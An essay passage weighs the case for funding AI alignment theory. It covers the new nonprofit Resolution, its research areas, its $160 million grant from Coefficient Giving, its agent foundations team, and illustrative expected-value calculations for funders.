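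This can reverse the undecided funder's choice. If u fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in the sharp but solvable world, theory would be worth about 0.009 to this funder, compared with 0.023 for empirical work. They would then spend their first two blocks on empirical work.

Skilled people are also scarcer than money. In September 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was publicly looking for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* invites people to start ambitious AI safety projects and describes critical problems that nobody has taken on. If a new theory group hires someone who would otherwise have run important experiments, the field gives up those experiments as well as the salary. It loses less when the group hires someone who would do agent theory anyway. Demski, for example, planned to continue it after leaving MIRI, so paying him to do so takes little away from empirical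 alignment.

### Resolution

The largest recent bet on alignment theory is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. The founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. They planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that developers' empirical work is unlikely to give good grounds for confidence before they train a superintelligence. Developers can observe how a model behaves in training and in tests, but they need to know how it will behave on long tasks in the outside world, where they have much less control. Their current methods may work, but give little insight into when those methods will stop working. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over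 from training and tests to the outside world.

Some of those reasons might come from a better science of neural networks, and others from asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably unlikely if developers use enough data and training time. Resolution does not predict such a proof for neural networks themselves. It proposes trying to prove the result under simplifying assumptions, then bringing actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It identifies no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so it proposes trying many.

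The announcement listed five areas of interest:

| Area | Main questions |
| --- | --- |
| Scalable oversight | How can AI help people judge AI's work, for example through debates between AIs? |
| Learning theory | How does training determine what a neural network learns and how it generalises? |
| Heuristic arguments | What does a model know, and how likely is it to do something very rare? |
| Game theory, including agent foundations | How do agents behave when they interact, and which rules lead to good outcomes? |
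| Personas | Which simple patterns underlie a model's behaviour? |

Resolution argues for putting these areas in one organization because a partial success in one might fill a gap in another. For instance, a debate between AIs might be safe if both debaters play perfectly, but that doesn't help if training never produces perfect players. Learning theory could show whether training will produce them. Separate groups that share ideas every six months would have only about six chances to combine them in three years. This argument favors one large hedge over several small ones, but the people making it were raising money for a large one.

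### Why automated research might need theory

Resolution plans to have AI do much of its research and thinks theory will help people decide which results to trust. Experiments and theoretical arguments can each expose bad ideas that the other would miss.

Suppose AIs propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which ten work. An experimental test passes all ten, but also passes 5 percent of the others, or about 50, so only one in six of the methods that pass works. If a theoretical check then passes the ten good methods and 5 percent of the remaining bad ones, about 12 methods remain and four in five of them work. These numbers are invented, and the improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes.

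Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave room for further experiments. It also isn't confident that automated research will work in time. *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that Resolution had translated work by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Resolution expects this to support later alignment research, but it doesn't test the vaguer work that a new theory also needs.

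### The $160 million grant

In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The total is more than 40 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2017. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base to other researchers and shared services.

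Resolution says it will use the grant to try either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard. One reason it gives for staying outside the AI companies is that it "might need to yell". A clear negative result could be very useful to an undecided funder, because it would help them judge how hard alignment is.

Resolution faces both objections to hedging. It says that no existing nonprofit theory group has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models, and that doing so within two or three years will be immensely difficult. It also admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and at launch it had no plans to hire people who still needed a lot of mentoring.

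### From theory to agent theory

Resolution's argument does not require a sharp left turn. Someone can expect steady progress and still doubt that good behaviour in tests will carry over to a superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes close to this position in *Import AI 461*. He thinks the industry copes reasonably well with today's failures because it can observe and fix them, but he wants better alignment techniques before AIs build large parts of their successors.

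This kind of doubt does not necessarily lead to agent theory. In Resolution's first list, agent foundations was one item under game theory, and most of the other items were about training or supervising neural networks. RESI, another new theory institute, likewise argues that tests can find failures but cannot rule out whole classes of them. It plans to follow the model of cryptography by defining safety properties precisely and designing mechanisms that guarantee them.

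By early September Resolution had also set up an agent foundations team, which included Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both formerly of MIRI. The team studies how minds form concepts, when agents can trust each other, and how to give game theory better foundations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes another belief behind this work, that people need a fundamentally new understanding of minds before they can build a superintelligence that does not cause extinction. That means being able to reason precisely about how an AI will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents.

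A funder who accepts this need might still hope that learning theory will meet it. To prefer agent theory, they must also think that the most important facts about such an AI are not mainly facts about neural networks. They might think this because they expect the AI to design a successor that isn't a neural network, or because they expect capable minds to converge on the same way of reasoning.

They also need to expect enough time to finish the theory. Gillen thinks agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying it. Suppose a long delay is 10 percent likely, and the team has a 30 percent chance of finishing a usable theory with the delay and a 2 percent chance without it. The overall chance of finishing is then 4.8 percent, and more than 60 percent of that comes from the case with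 a delay. A funder who considers a long delay almost impossible would have a much better reason to back learning theory or scalable oversight, which developers could start using on the models they already train.
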